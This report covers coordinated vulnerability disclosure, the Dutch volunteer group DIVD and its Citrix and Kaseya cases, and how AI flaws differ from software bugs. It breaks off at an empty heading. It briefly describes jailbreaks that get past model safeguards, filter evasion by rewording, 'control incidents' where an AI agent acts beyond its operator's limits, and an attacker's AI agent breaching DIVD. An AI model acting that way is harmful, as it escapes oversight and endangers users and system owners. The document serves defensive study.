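# Coordinated disclosure and incident response for AI systems, and the part played by volunteers and other non-state participants

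## How vulnerability disclosure and incident response work, and who volunteers

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files or running commands without a password. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a weakness privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it on an agreed schedule. Incident response means stopping the damage once an intruder is inside a network or a system has started to misbehave. Many organisations do both, because an intrusion often exposes a weakness nobody knew about.

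Employees of software companies and governments do much of the work of vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Volunteers do the rest, such as hobbyists who take apart their own devices, programmers who maintain open-source code in their evenings, and engineers who help a town hall respond to an incident unpaid. The arrangements they all work under developed for ordinary software from the late 1980s onward. Since 2023, some of the same institutions have also taken reports about AI systems, whose faults resemble software bugs in some ways but disrupt the established procedures in others.

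### From discovery to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. The phases below come from *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, CERT/CC's adaptation of an international standard on handling vulnerabilities.

The process starts when a person, an organisation or, lately, an AI system discovers a vulnerability. The finder usually reports it to the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the product. During validation, the vendor checks that the report is correct. Some reports describe known problems, and others leave out details needed to reproduce the fault. Valid reports then join a queue, since developers rarely have time to deal with every report on the day it arrives. Next, the vendor prepares a patch, or a workaround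 if a patch is not feasible, and the reporter confirms that it works. The parties then publish advisories, and everyone who runs the product has to install the fix.

CERT/CC uses the term "vendor" for any individual or organisation that created or maintains a product, so it includes the maintainers of open-source software. An unpaid programmer who maintains a product therefore has the same duties of validation, repair and publication as a company with a security department.

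The embargo is the period between the report and publication, when only those preparing the fix know of the weakness. The reason for secrecy is that a public warning without a remedy helps attackers more than users. But as CERT/CC observes, a leak becomes more likely with every added party and every added week, and someone else can find the same flaw. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is usually a reason to publish sooner.

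Disclosure does not require a coordinator. When deciding whether to coordinate a case, CERT/CC considers whether the flaw affects several vendors, whether it could do nationwide or worldwide damage, whether the finder and vendor need a mediator, and whether the finder wants to stay anonymous. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff may turn away a valid report because the flaw is minor or they are short of time.

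### The 90-day limit

Vendors have reason to delay fixing flaws, because repairs cost money and a flaw that nobody knows about causes no embarrassment. Finders and coordinators respond by setting a deadline for publication. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets this limit, but allows less time if attackers are exploiting the flaw and more if the repair requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC defends the rule by arguing that people who find flaws and see no responsible route to publication often feel they must go public on their own to force the vendor to act.

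Vendors today customarily get 90 days to fix a reported flaw before it is made public, although the spread of AI tools that find flaws has begun to weaken this custom. Project Zero, a team of Google employees who hunt for flaws in widely used products, uses this limit. Under its policy (Google Project Zero, 2019), if a vendor ships a fix within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to update. A vendor that misses the deadline but commits to a fix within the following 14 days gets those extra days. Otherwise, Project Zero publishes the report on day 90, even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. The limit is 7 days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

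Before setting a deadline, researchers at Google let vendors choose the timetable for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By 29 July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities reported under the deadline. Of these, 95 had gone public without a patch, and vendors had met the terms in the other 95.5% of cases. Google has extended the limit only ten times, the longest being the 216 days it allowed for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors.

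CERT/CC and Google Project Zero disagree about who should know of a vulnerability during the embargo. CERT/CC generally shares a report with anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, including unaffected vendors, its own sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure it believes to be at risk. Project Zero declines requests for wider sharing by default. In its experience, such sharing meant more leaks, slower patches and no consistent rule for who was included. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them probably depends on how many products contain the flaw.

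### A worked example

In this invented example, a hobbyist examines her own home router and finds that a stranger can take it over by sending a malformed message. The flaw is in an open-source library that three router makers use, here called Alder, Birch and Cedar. She reports it to a coordinator on 3 March 2026 and sets a 90-day deadline, following Project Zero's terms.

| Day | Date | What happens |
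|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 March | The coordinator receives the report and the clock starts |
| 3 | 6 March | The coordinator reproduces the flaw and alerts the library's maintainer and all three makers |
| 10 | 13 March | Alder and Birch confirm the flaw; Cedar does not reply |
| 21 | 24 March | The coordinator reaches Cedar's engineers through a second contact |
| 38 | 10 April | The maintainer shares a patch privately; the finder tests it and gets past it |
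| 45 | 17 April | The maintainer shares a corrected patch |
| 70 | 12 May | Alder and Birch have updates ready and hold them back |
| 84 | 26 May | Cedar commits to releasing its update on 9 June |
| 90 | 1 June | The limit passes; the finder grants the short extension |
| 98 | 9 June | All three makers release updates, the maintainer publishes the patch, and advisories appear |
| 120 | 1 July | The finder publishes the technical details |

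Alder and Birch hold back a finished repair for four weeks for Cedar's sake, leaving their own customers exposed, because attackers study patches. Once Alder's update is out, anyone can compare the old code with the new, see what changed and attack a Cedar router. The problem is worse for the maintainer, since open-source projects usually work in public. Google Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosing the flaw.

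If Cedar had promised nothing, the details would have come out on 1 June and Cedar's customers would have had no update. If attacks had begun on 22 April, Google's 7-day rule would have brought publication forward to 29 April, with a workaround replacing at least some of the patches. A fourth router maker might also use the library without the coordinator knowing. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the delay between a supplier's fix and its arrival in other companies' products the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, his team began a trial in July 2025 in which it announces, within about a week of each report, which vendor or project received it, which product is affected and when the 90 days expire, with no technical detail. In the example, the fourth maker could have noticed the library's name by about 10 March.

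### Whether publication speeds up repair

The best-known measurement comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They assembled records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security news and data service, and estimated what statisticians call a hazard: the chance that a vendor that has not yet released a patch will do so at a given moment. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. To see what such a multiplier means, take a vendor with a constant 1% chance of patching on any day. Its average wait is 1/0.01, or 100 days. At 2.5% a day the average falls to 40. (The percentages are made up; only the multiplier comes from the research.)

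Arora and colleagues also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors patched severe flaws faster and flaws CERT had not disclosed more slowly. An earlier version of the paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that immediate disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner. It suggested that CERT/CC's closer contacts with vendors and its technical analysis might explain the difference its involvement made.

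It is less clear how far to trust this finding. The study data replotted by the blog Shape of Code (2016) cover 2001 to 2003, before most software updated itself. The blogger drew simple survival curves, which show the share of flaws still unpatched over time, and used them to challenge the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. Raw curves do not adjust for differences such as severity, so they do not refute the hazard estimate, but they are a reason not to rely on it alone. Arora and colleagues also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas the 90-day limit that finders use today works mainly through the threat of publication. The evidence for that threat's effect is Project Zero's own record, which has no comparison group. I would not call the effect proven, but it is better supported than the alternative, which Google's researchers tried for a decade with poor results.

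### Policies, bounties and the catalogue of flaws

A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organisation's published statement of what outsiders may test and how to report what they find. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. An organisation such as a town council can publish a policy without ever paying for reports, but a company that pays bounties also needs a policy to determine which reports it owes money for.

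HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* presents a bounty programme as a sign that a vendor's handling of reports has matured, a view that suits HackerOne's business of running such programmes. A finder who collects a bounty can still be a volunteer, because nobody hired her to look and she would have earned nothing if she hadn't found a vulnerability.

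CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the shared catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier, so that people have a common name for a flaw once it is public. The non-profit MITRE runs it, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is its sole sponsor. Other organisations assign most of the identifiers. At the end of March 2026, 502 organisations, known as CVE Numbering Authorities, had the right to assign them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many are vendors that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. CERT/CC gives an affected vendor with that status the first chance to assign an identifier. It assigns the identifier itself when no such vendor exists, when the vendor declines, or when several vendors are involved and it is unclear which should assign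 it.

The catalogue held about 327,000 records by April 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a Cisco engineer counted 174 new entries a day, up from 132 a day in 2025, and forecast about 70,000 for the year. At the same conference, a CISA official said that AI companies should be better represented in the programme. One reason is that their models now find flaws in large numbers.

### Response teams and national coordinators

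When an incident occurs, a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) works out what happened and how far it has spread, cuts off the affected machines or accounts, removes the intruder, restores service from clean copies and warns those at risk. The order of these steps matters, because a team that wipes a machine before copying its logs destroys the evidence of how the intruder got in. A company's own team can switch off the company's servers, while a national CSIRT more often warns, advises and passes on information.

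Response plans therefore try to settle in advance who decides what during an incident. *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, has a chapter on types of AI incident and sets out playbooks for handling them. It also includes a RACI chart, which records who does each task, who answers for it, and whom to consult or inform.

CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, was founded in 1988 and was the world's first such team, according to the university's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. For most of its history, its staff coordinated cases by relaying each message through encrypted email. That became unworkable as cases involved more vendors, and in March 2020 CERT/CC began moving cases to a web platform, VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment). In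 CERT/CC's *VINCE* (2020), the announcement to vendors, Art Manion explained that his team was deliberately giving up its role as the hub of all communication. Finders and vendors would talk to each other in one shared forum per case, and vendors could still contact CERT/CC privately.

The platform accepts anonymous reports, but a finder who wants to join the discussion must register, according to CERT/CC's *Getting a VINCE account*. Anonymous reporters therefore have no say in what happens after they report a flaw. CISA also sponsors CERT/CC's *VINCE*, so the same American agency backs two central parts of the world's disclosure system, the catalogue and this platform.

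Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) recounts that researchers at the institute concluded in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own response team. The university announced the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) that November. People report AI problems to it through the same form they use for any other vulnerability. Greg Touhill, who directs the institute's CERT division, told Federal News Network that reports were already arriving about corrupted data supplies, attacks on algorithms and outsiders probing AI systems to learn how they worked. All of the reports were under embargo at the time. He added that developers had caused some of the problems themselves by skipping ordinary good practice in a race to market.

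European law gives a similar intermediary role to public bodies. NIS2, the EU's second directive on network and information security, requires every member state to designate one of its CSIRTs as coordinator. Article 12, as reproduced in RGPD's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a European vulnerability database*, requires that team to act as a "trusted intermediary" between the person who reports a flaw and the manufacturer or provider, at the request of either. The team identifies and contacts the organisations concerned, helps the reporter, and negotiates the timetable for publication. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) notes that the same article establishes a European vulnerability database under ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

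An ENISA survey, summarised in ENCAVIBS's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policies in the EU*, found that only four member states had a national disclosure policy before the directive. ENISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives 17 October 2024 as the deadline for the rest. The national examples in ENISA's *CVD Policy* show uneven progress. Germany's cybersecurity office has a working channel for anonymous reports, while Greece has named its coordinator in law but is still drafting the rules under which it will operate. Having a coordinator does not protect a finder from prosecution. ENISA lists such protection among the purposes of the national policies, but its strength depends on each country's criminal law.

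### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a shared form for reporting AI flaws, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This is nearly CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, extended from security to safety and other undesirable effects. The paper defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. It defines both a hazard and a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, because safety engineers speak of hazards while security professionals speak of vulnerabilities in software.

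A medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose whenever the user claims to be a nurse has a flaw from the day it ships, which a safety engineer would call a hazard. If a patient takes the dose, that is an incident. Incidents also include control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that no one instructed and that violate limits its operator set. Flaws and incidents can overlap. A policy violation counts as an incident even if no one is harmed, so a tester who tricks a live product into breaking its rules has arguably both found a flaw and caused an incident.

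Touhill thinks that the similarities between AI and other software far outweigh the differences, and that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. He is surely right about the servers, libraries and interfaces around a model, but the model's own behaviour is harder to fit into the phases above.

Validation is the first step to suffer, because a language model picks each word partly at random, and the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and forbidden instructions on the next. Touhill told Federal News Network that with generative AI one can never quite get back to the instant when the problem occurred, and that it is extremely difficult to tell an attack from a defect. Suppose a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, works one time in ten. A vendor's analyst who tries it five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing it work and closing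 the report. She needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A useful report therefore states a success rate and exactly which system the finder tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the route of access and the user's location, but most reporting forms ask for little beyond the model's name.

Repair also works differently for AI models. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines in ordinary software and rewrite them. A model's behaviour arises from billions of numbers set during training, so there is no line such as "trust anyone who claims to be a nurse" to delete. The developer can retrain the model on corrected examples, which takes time and may disturb other behaviour, or add a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs. A filter is quicker, but a rewording may get past it. Either repair tends to make the fault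 rarer rather than eliminate it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can at least update it for every user at once, without waiting for them to install anything. If anyone can download the model, old copies stay in circulation permanently.

One flaw can also affect many systems. When dozens of products use the same underlying model, they inherit its faults, just as the three routers inherited the library's. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a person who spots a problem in one system is "not looking across all the vendors" to see who shares it. Coordinators have dealt with such cases for years, and McIlvenny wants to use the same tools, including CVE identifiers. But some jailbreaks also work on models that different companies trained separately. Longpre and colleagues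 call these universal flaws and point out that the finder must currently report them to each developer in turn. These flaws don't come from a shared library, and no maintainer could write one patch for everyone.

Publishing a flaw before it is fixed also carries a different risk for AI systems. Google Project Zero argues that releasing a few unfixed bugs gives attackers little, because each report typically describes only one part of an attack, and building the rest takes skill and money. A jailbreak, however, is often a paragraph of text that anyone can copy and use. The argument for a hard disclosure deadline is therefore much weaker for jailbreaks than for flaws in a phone's operating system.

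### Four kinds of volunteer

The word "volunteer" covers people in very different positions. Finders look for weaknesses, sometimes in their own equipment and sometimes by scanning strangers' machines, and report them. Responders help an organisation that is already in trouble, which requires access to its network and often to its confidential data. Maintainers look after code that other people run, and any mistakes they make are included in every copy. Attackers break into or disrupt systems for a cause, usually a national one in wartime. They do security work in the technical sense, but their targets have not agreed to it.

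Three questions apply to all of them: who authorised the work, who the people doing it answer to, and what happens if they do harm. An employee's contract partly settles all three, while a volunteer may have no written agreement.

For the hobbyist with the router, the answers can change with each step she takes. While she tests her own device, she needs nobody's permission, answers only to the law, and can break little beyond her own internet connection. If she then scans the internet to count vulnerable routers, she is probing other people's devices on her own authority. If she logs in to one of them to install the fix, she may be helping its owner, but in many countries she is committing a crime.

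## The Dutch volunteers who scan the internet for vulnerable systems

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a non-profit whose volunteers search the internet for vulnerable systems and warn their owners free of charge. Victor Gevers, a hacker who had been sending such warnings for twenty years, registered it as a foundation in September 2019 with Astrid Oosenbrug, a former member of parliament, and the writer Chris van 't Hof. DIVD's *We are the safe-keepers of the digital world* gives the size of the team as over 130. Most of the volunteers have day jobs in security, and in a recruitment notice, DIVD asks researchers for four to eight hours a week.

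### The Citrix crisis

DIVD was less than three months old when Citrix, an American software company, announced a critical flaw in equipment that many organisations use to let staff work from home. An attacker could run commands on the equipment without a password. On 17 December 2019 Citrix had no patch, only a workaround that later proved unreliable. Positive Technologies, the firm whose employee found the flaw, estimated that 80,000 companies in 158 countries were at risk (van 't Hof, 2020, *CASE*). On 11 January 2020 two groups published code that made an attack trivial.

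Response teams around the world had issued warnings by then. But a public warning helps only an administrator who reads it and knows their organisation runs the product. According to van 't Hof, government teams had neither the permission nor the ability to find the exposed servers and write to each owner. Matthijs Koot, a researcher, had found some 600 vulnerable systems by scanning Dutch internet addresses on 9 and 10 January. On 13 January Frank Breedijk, a professional security officer, announced a Security Hotline that would contact the owner of each one. According to his slides, the hotline later became DIVD's CSIRT (Breedijk, in *Making the internet more secure*).

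### One case from start to finish

DIVD takes on flaws that carry a high risk or could have a high impact. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it decides which to handle first by how many systems are exposed online and whether attackers are already using the flaw. The Citrix flaw easily qualified because the US standards institute NIST had scored it 9.8 out of 10 and attackers were scanning for victims.

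The team then opens a case file, a public web page with a case number, the name of the person leading the case, the affected versions, advice and a dated log. The first was the Citrix file, DIVD-2020-00001 (DIVD, 2020). Next, the volunteers scan for vulnerable systems. In the Citrix case, they looked for servers where they could tell from outside that the workaround was missing or had failed.

The first warnings went out on 14 January. Breedijk had written a script that e-mailed each organisation at addresses it was likely to have, such as info@ and security@. He also sorted the list by network and sent each operator its share, because internet providers can identify their customers, which volunteers usually can't do. KPN, the largest Dutch telecom company, forwarded a large part of the warnings. Z-CERT, the response team for Dutch healthcare, got in touch after seeing press coverage, and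 Breedijk picked out the hospitals on the list for it. DIVD's e-mails now identify the affected machine, explain what an attacker could do with it and list the steps to take.

On 16 January the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the workaround was unreliable and advised organisations to consider switching the servers off. The hotline stopped scanning and reporting, presumably because its advice relied on the same workaround. It started again the next day, after the NCSC clarified what it meant.

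After sending warnings, DIVD repeats the scan. On 5 February, 70 of the original systems still lacked the workaround. The volunteers assumed that intruders were already inside these systems and wrote to the owners again. By early March five systems were left, so new volunteers telephoned the owners. Four organisations welcomed the call and acted immediately. At the fifth, the volunteers could not get past an unwilling receptionist. DIVD closed the case on 9 March.

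Through its repeated scans, DIVD also found that about 450 of the servers held wildcard certificates, which are valid for every web address under an organisation's name. A thief who copied one could intercept traffic well beyond the Citrix server. DIVD opened another case for these certificates.

The volunteers' effect is harder to measure. DIVD has put the number of vulnerable Dutch systems at 546, about 600 and 700 in different accounts. Van 't Hof concedes that he cannot separate the effect of DIVD's warnings from that of everyone else's. The yearly totals DIVD publishes don't show the effect either, because they count warnings sent, whether or not they led to a repair. Those totals add up to 200 cases and about 1.4 million vulnerable addresses since 2020, with a peak of 509,098 addresses in 2024 and a fall to 90,304 in 2025.

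### Kaseya: the attackers get there first

The volunteers found the Kaseya flaw themselves, whereas the Citrix flaw was already public when they became involved. Kaseya, a Miami company, makes VSA, a program that managed service providers use to run their customers' computers remotely. VSA lets a provider install software on all its customers' machines at once, so anyone who takes over the provider's VSA server can do the same.

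As Oudshoorn (2021) explains in *Kaseya Case Update*, DIVD was running a broad investigation of administration tools such as Kaseya's VSA. In spring 2021 one of its researchers, Wietse Boonstra, found seven flaws in VSA. The worst, CVE-2021-30116, leaked login credentials to anyone who visited a download page and scored 10 out of 10 for severity. DIVD scanned the internet for exposed servers on 2 April, contacted Kaseya on 6 April and held a video conference with the company the next day. A scan on 8 April found 1,799 vulnerable systems, according to *Report DIVD-2021-00002* (Janssen, 2021).

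Kaseya cooperated and fixed the flaws in batches. The case file *DIVD-2021-00011* (Oudshoorn, 2021) dates the fixes for four of them to 8 May or earlier, but Janssen dates the releases up to two weeks later. On 4 June DIVD gave Kaseya a list of the exposed servers it had found. On 26 June Kaseya fixed the credentials leak on the servers it ran itself. Customers who ran VSA on their own machines were due to get the same version on 7 July, according to CRN's *Kaseya Was Warned In April Of Vulnerability Exploited By REvil Gang*.

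On Friday 2 July, at the start of a holiday weekend in the United States, the REvil gang used VSA to spread ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. The gang exploited two flaws, and DIVD's *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* (2021) confirms that the volunteers had already reported one of them. Janssen identifies that flaw as the credentials leak. Kaseya shut down its own service and told customers to switch off their servers.

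The attack came 87 days after DIVD's first contact with the company. Nobody was late by the industry's usual standard, because Google Project Zero's 90-day limit would have expired on 5 July and the release planned for 7 July would have fallen within its 14-day extension. A shorter limit might have made things worse. CERT/CC's 45 days would have ended on 21 May, when some 2,300 servers were online and the worst flaw had no fix.

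How REvil learned of the flaw remains unclear. The gang may have found it independently, which is a risk in any embargo. DIVD had also e-mailed its trusted partners on the day it first contacted Kaseya. Project Zero refuses this sort of early sharing because it has led to leaks, but no evidence connects DIVD's e-mail to the attack.

DIVD published limited details on 7 July and the full details in April 2022. Unlike CERT/CC and Project Zero, it sets no fixed deadline. It negotiates a "reasonable time span" with each vendor, which can be very long. Jesse Meijer, a DIVD volunteer, found serious flaws in December 2021 in SicommNet Basec, a system that American public bodies use for procurement. The company ignored phone calls, e-mails and LinkedIn messages for more than three years, and did not answer CISA either. DIVD waited until then to advise people to stop using the product. This was its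 first such warning without a fix, as recounted in Tweakers' *Hackerscollectief DIVD waarschuwt voor het eerst voor bug zonder oplossing*. DIVD still withheld the code demonstrating the attack. A fixed deadline would have served users better here, because they gained nothing from the wait.

### Whether Dutch systems reached zero in two days

When the ransomware struck, Kaseya asked Boonstra and Gevers for help. The volunteers already knew how to recognise VSA servers and where most of them were. They scanned repeatedly, wrote to network owners and passed the results to Kaseya. Each result included a customer number, so Kaseya could tell a particular customer which machine to switch off.

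Van 't Hof told Computer Weekly that within two days "we had zero vulnerable companies here in the Netherlands" (*How Dutch hackers are working to make the internet safe*). The scan results behind the claim are in *Kaseya Case Update 3* (Oudshoorn, 2021).

| Scan | Suspected servers worldwide | In the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| First baseline | 2,238 | 84 |
| Second baseline | 2,254 | 72 |
| Night of 3 July | 591 | 28 |
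| Daytime, 3 July | 197 | 3 |
| 4 July | 138 | 0 |
| 5 July | 88 | 0 |
| 6 July | 68 | 0 |

DIVD's count of zero is correct, but it includes only servers that its scanners could reach from the internet. DIVD could not tell from the scan whether a server was offline because its owner had switched it off as a precaution or because the ransomware had already hit it. None of the servers missing from the scan had the final patch, since Kaseya had not released it to these customers. An accurate version of the claim would be that no suspected server was still reachable.

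The volunteers probably deserve less of the credit than the table suggests. Nearly three quarters of the servers had gone offline by the night of 3 July, and DIVD's log of the response (DIVD (2021)) records its notifications under that date. Kaseya's own instruction to switch everything off probably explains most of this first fall. The next fall is stronger evidence that DIVD helped. Between the night of 3 July and 4 July, the worldwide count fell by about three quarters, while the Dutch count fell from 28 to zero. DIVD had its best contacts in the Netherlands, and they may well have made the difference, although 28 servers is a small sample.

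Van 't Hof also suggested that the warnings potentially saved 1.5 million victims. He based this figure on 2,200 service providers with 100 to 1,000 customers each, which makes it an estimate of how many organisations the flaw exposed. Counting them all as saved assumes that REvil would have reached every one and that no one would have switched off a server without DIVD's e-mail.

### Who vouches for the volunteers

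DIVD scans systems without an invitation from their owners or a legal mandate, so much depends on whom it admits and how it supervises them. New volunteers must be known to existing members, an arrangement van 't Hof calls a web of trust. DIVD also screens them and requires a certificate of conduct, a Dutch government statement that a person's record shows no offence relevant to the role. Nobody works on a project alone.

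DIVD's *CODE OF CONDUCT 2.1* sets out what its volunteers may do. They must avoid damaging systems, downloading "too much personal data" or leaving back doors. They report flaws and never repair them; a more recent proposal to patch strangers' servers would go further. In public they give only statistics and do not name the organisations they have warned. The board decides whether a volunteer who breaks the rules loses their DIVD account, so the organisation largely polices itself. Outsiders can at least check its work against the case files and closing reports, and the Kaseya reports are detailed enough to show where DIVD's dates disagree.

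Outside organizations fund DIVD. Huntress, an American security company, gave $100,000 after the Kaseya case, and other companies that sell to managed service providers pledged another $75,000. The Digital Trust Centre, a Dutch government body that helps businesses with security, granted €192,000 for staff. The researchers remain unpaid, "to keep it pure," as van 't Hof put it. Donations from the software industry could still create a conflict of interest, because DIVD may one day have to report a flaw in a donor's product. Van 't Hof told Computer Weekly that he wanted a guaranteed independent research board within three years.

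The relationship with the state is close but informal. The NCSC did not recognise DIVD as a response team but made a separate arrangement to work with it. Breedijk's slides list the NCSC among the partners that pass on warnings. According to Van 't Hof, the Dutch Safety Board, which investigates disasters, also concluded that volunteers who search for vulnerabilities are essential. DIVD insists in its code that it does not serve governments or law enforcement, yet four of its listed cases involve notifying victims in connection with Operation Endgame, an international police action against malware networks. DIVD is therefore closer to the police than its code implies, although warning victims is different from pursuing suspects.

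### What Dutch law allows

DIVD's statements about its legal position are hard to reconcile. In its FAQ, it asserts that Dutch case law is "clear", that people may commit minor hacks to prevent worse ones, and that the prosecution service and the NCSC endorse its approach, but it cites no ruling or letter there. In its code of conduct, it admits that it works "at the edges of what is legally allowed".

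Dutch criminal law punishes intentional and unlawful entry into a computer system with up to two years in prison, and it has no exemption for researchers. The courts have developed a test that they apply after the fact, and the code of conduct of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) adopts its three parts. Societal need means that the act protects the public and serves no private interest. Proportionality means that the finder does no more than the purpose requires. Subsidiarity means that the finder had no less intrusive way to achieve that purpose.

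A good motive does not excuse everything a person does inside someone else's system. In 2013 the district court of Oost-Brabant fined Henk Krol, a Dutch politician, €750 after he used another person's login details to enter a medical laboratory's system and show how poorly it protected patients' records. The court accepted that exposing the weakness served the public, but fined him because he had opened and printed more records than he needed to make the point.

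DIVD's work on Citrix would probably pass. Attackers were already exploiting the weakness, hundreds of servers remained vulnerable despite general warnings, and the volunteers could detect the weakness from outside without reading anyone's files. A volunteer who opened a few documents on one of those servers to convince a sceptical owner would be in much the same position as Krol.

Prosecutors apply the same three criteria when deciding whether to bring a case, under a policy the Dutch prosecution service issued in 2013 and revised in 2020. In December 2020 they cleared Gevers, then DIVD's chairman, who had reported that he guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account and logged in. The White House denied this, but the prosecutors concluded that he had logged in and had acted responsibly. *Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide for governments by the think tank interface, counts legal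 protection and certainty for finders among the baseline measures a state should take. Gevers's case shows that the Dutch policy offers a good deal of protection but less certainty, since a finder may have to wait for prosecutors to examine the facts.

A volunteer who goes too far risks a fine, and a conviction could also cost them their certificate of conduct, and with it their place at DIVD and perhaps their job, since most volunteers work in security. An owner whose server crashed during a test could sue for the damage. DIVD keeps logs partly in case of such disputes, but its code makes each researcher responsible for following the rules. The Dutch test also binds only Dutch authorities. DIVD requires its volunteers to live in the Netherlands for legal reasons, but they scan machines all over the world, and the machines' owners can complain to police in their own countries. Some countries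 have comparable protections. In the United States, for example, federal prosecutors have a policy against charging good-faith researchers.

### The objection to scanning without consent

DIVD tests servers without asking their owners, and many owners would object to this whatever its intentions. Its code describes the data it collects as "gathered without informed consent". In *Why did you scan me?*, DIVD tells people who notice its scanners that it offers neither an opt-in nor an opt-out. It argues that its tests are as light as possible and that no other method would have the same effect. It publishes the addresses it scans from, so owners can block them, though it advises against this.

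The reply is convincing for the lightest tests. To find Kaseya servers, the volunteers requested three files that each server gave to any visitor and checked them for telltale patterns, which is hard to call breaking in. Asking owners for consent first, as critics want, is also impractical here, because the owners who most need a warning often don't know their system is exposed, and the volunteers can't ask them until they have found the system.

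DIVD's code also allows more intrusive tests, using scripts based on published attack code, when a volunteer needs to confirm that a flaw is present. Such a script makes the server do something its owner meant to prevent, even if only briefly, and may crash a fragile machine. The objection is a serious one for these tests. The legal test requires the volunteers to show that a simpler check would not have been enough, and they should have to show this separately for each flaw.

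Even a light test carries another risk, because a scan produces a list of vulnerable machines, sometimes millions of them, that would be useful to a criminal. The owners of those machines never agreed to let DIVD keep the information. On 21 September 2026 an attacker using an AI agent broke into DIVD through two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, the open-source helpdesk software it used. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), the agent took full control of the server within seconds and copied data. The volunteers described the attack as "loud and very very messy". The agent chose each step itself, made some foolish mistakes and left long comments in its code, which made it easier for the volunteers to reconstruct what it had done.

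DIVD reported the breach to the Dutch privacy regulator and the NCSC, and discussed its options with the police. By 1 October, DIVD had not said which data the agent had reached, so outsiders could not tell whether it included lists of vulnerable systems. DIVD said the separation of its internal networks and its team's response had stopped the attack from spreading.

DIVD then handled its own incident as a case. It notified Zammad's makers, scanned for other exposed installations and began to warn their owners. It also went public before a fix existed, telling users to upgrade to version 7, where the more dangerous flaw could not be exploited, or to take the software offline. Going public this early is usual practice when attackers are already using a flaw, and DIVD did so much sooner than it had with SicommNet.

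### Exposed AI software

DIVD has done little visible work on AI systems. Its recruitment notice includes AI among the subjects its research teams study, but none of the cases that DIVD lists as open or recently closed concerns AI software. Those cases involve car chargers, solar equipment, routers and business applications.

The volunteers would find many exposed AI systems if they scanned for them. Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer, and many people have left it open to the internet. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. About half could run code or connect to other systems, so a stranger could use them for more than generating text for free.

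DIVD's routine would suit this problem well. After reading an e-mail, an owner can fix the problem in minutes by closing the server to outsiders or putting a password on it. Delivering the e-mail would be harder. A host on a home connection has no security@ address, so the volunteers would depend on internet providers in 130 countries to forward the warning, and most of those providers have no arrangement with DIVD like the one KPN made in 2020.

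## Volunteer cyber corps run by US states

Several US states have formed a civilian cyber corps of volunteer security professionals. The state vets and trains them in advance, then sends them, usually unpaid, to organisations that ask for help. States formed these groups because a small town hit by ransomware may have no employee who can repair the damage, and private help can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The volunteers work inside the victim's network with the victim's permission, whereas DIVD's volunteers work outside government command and leave the repair to the owner after sending a warning.

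Michigan started the first corps in 2013. By October 2017 it had never been deployed, because the volunteers could act only if the governor declared a cyber emergency and he never had, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Michigan Governor Signs Volunteer Cyber Corps Bill* (2017). A new law then removed that condition. Wisconsin set up its teams in 2014, and Ohio passed a law creating its reserve in 2019. New Jersey launched its corps in December 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

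### Choosing the volunteers

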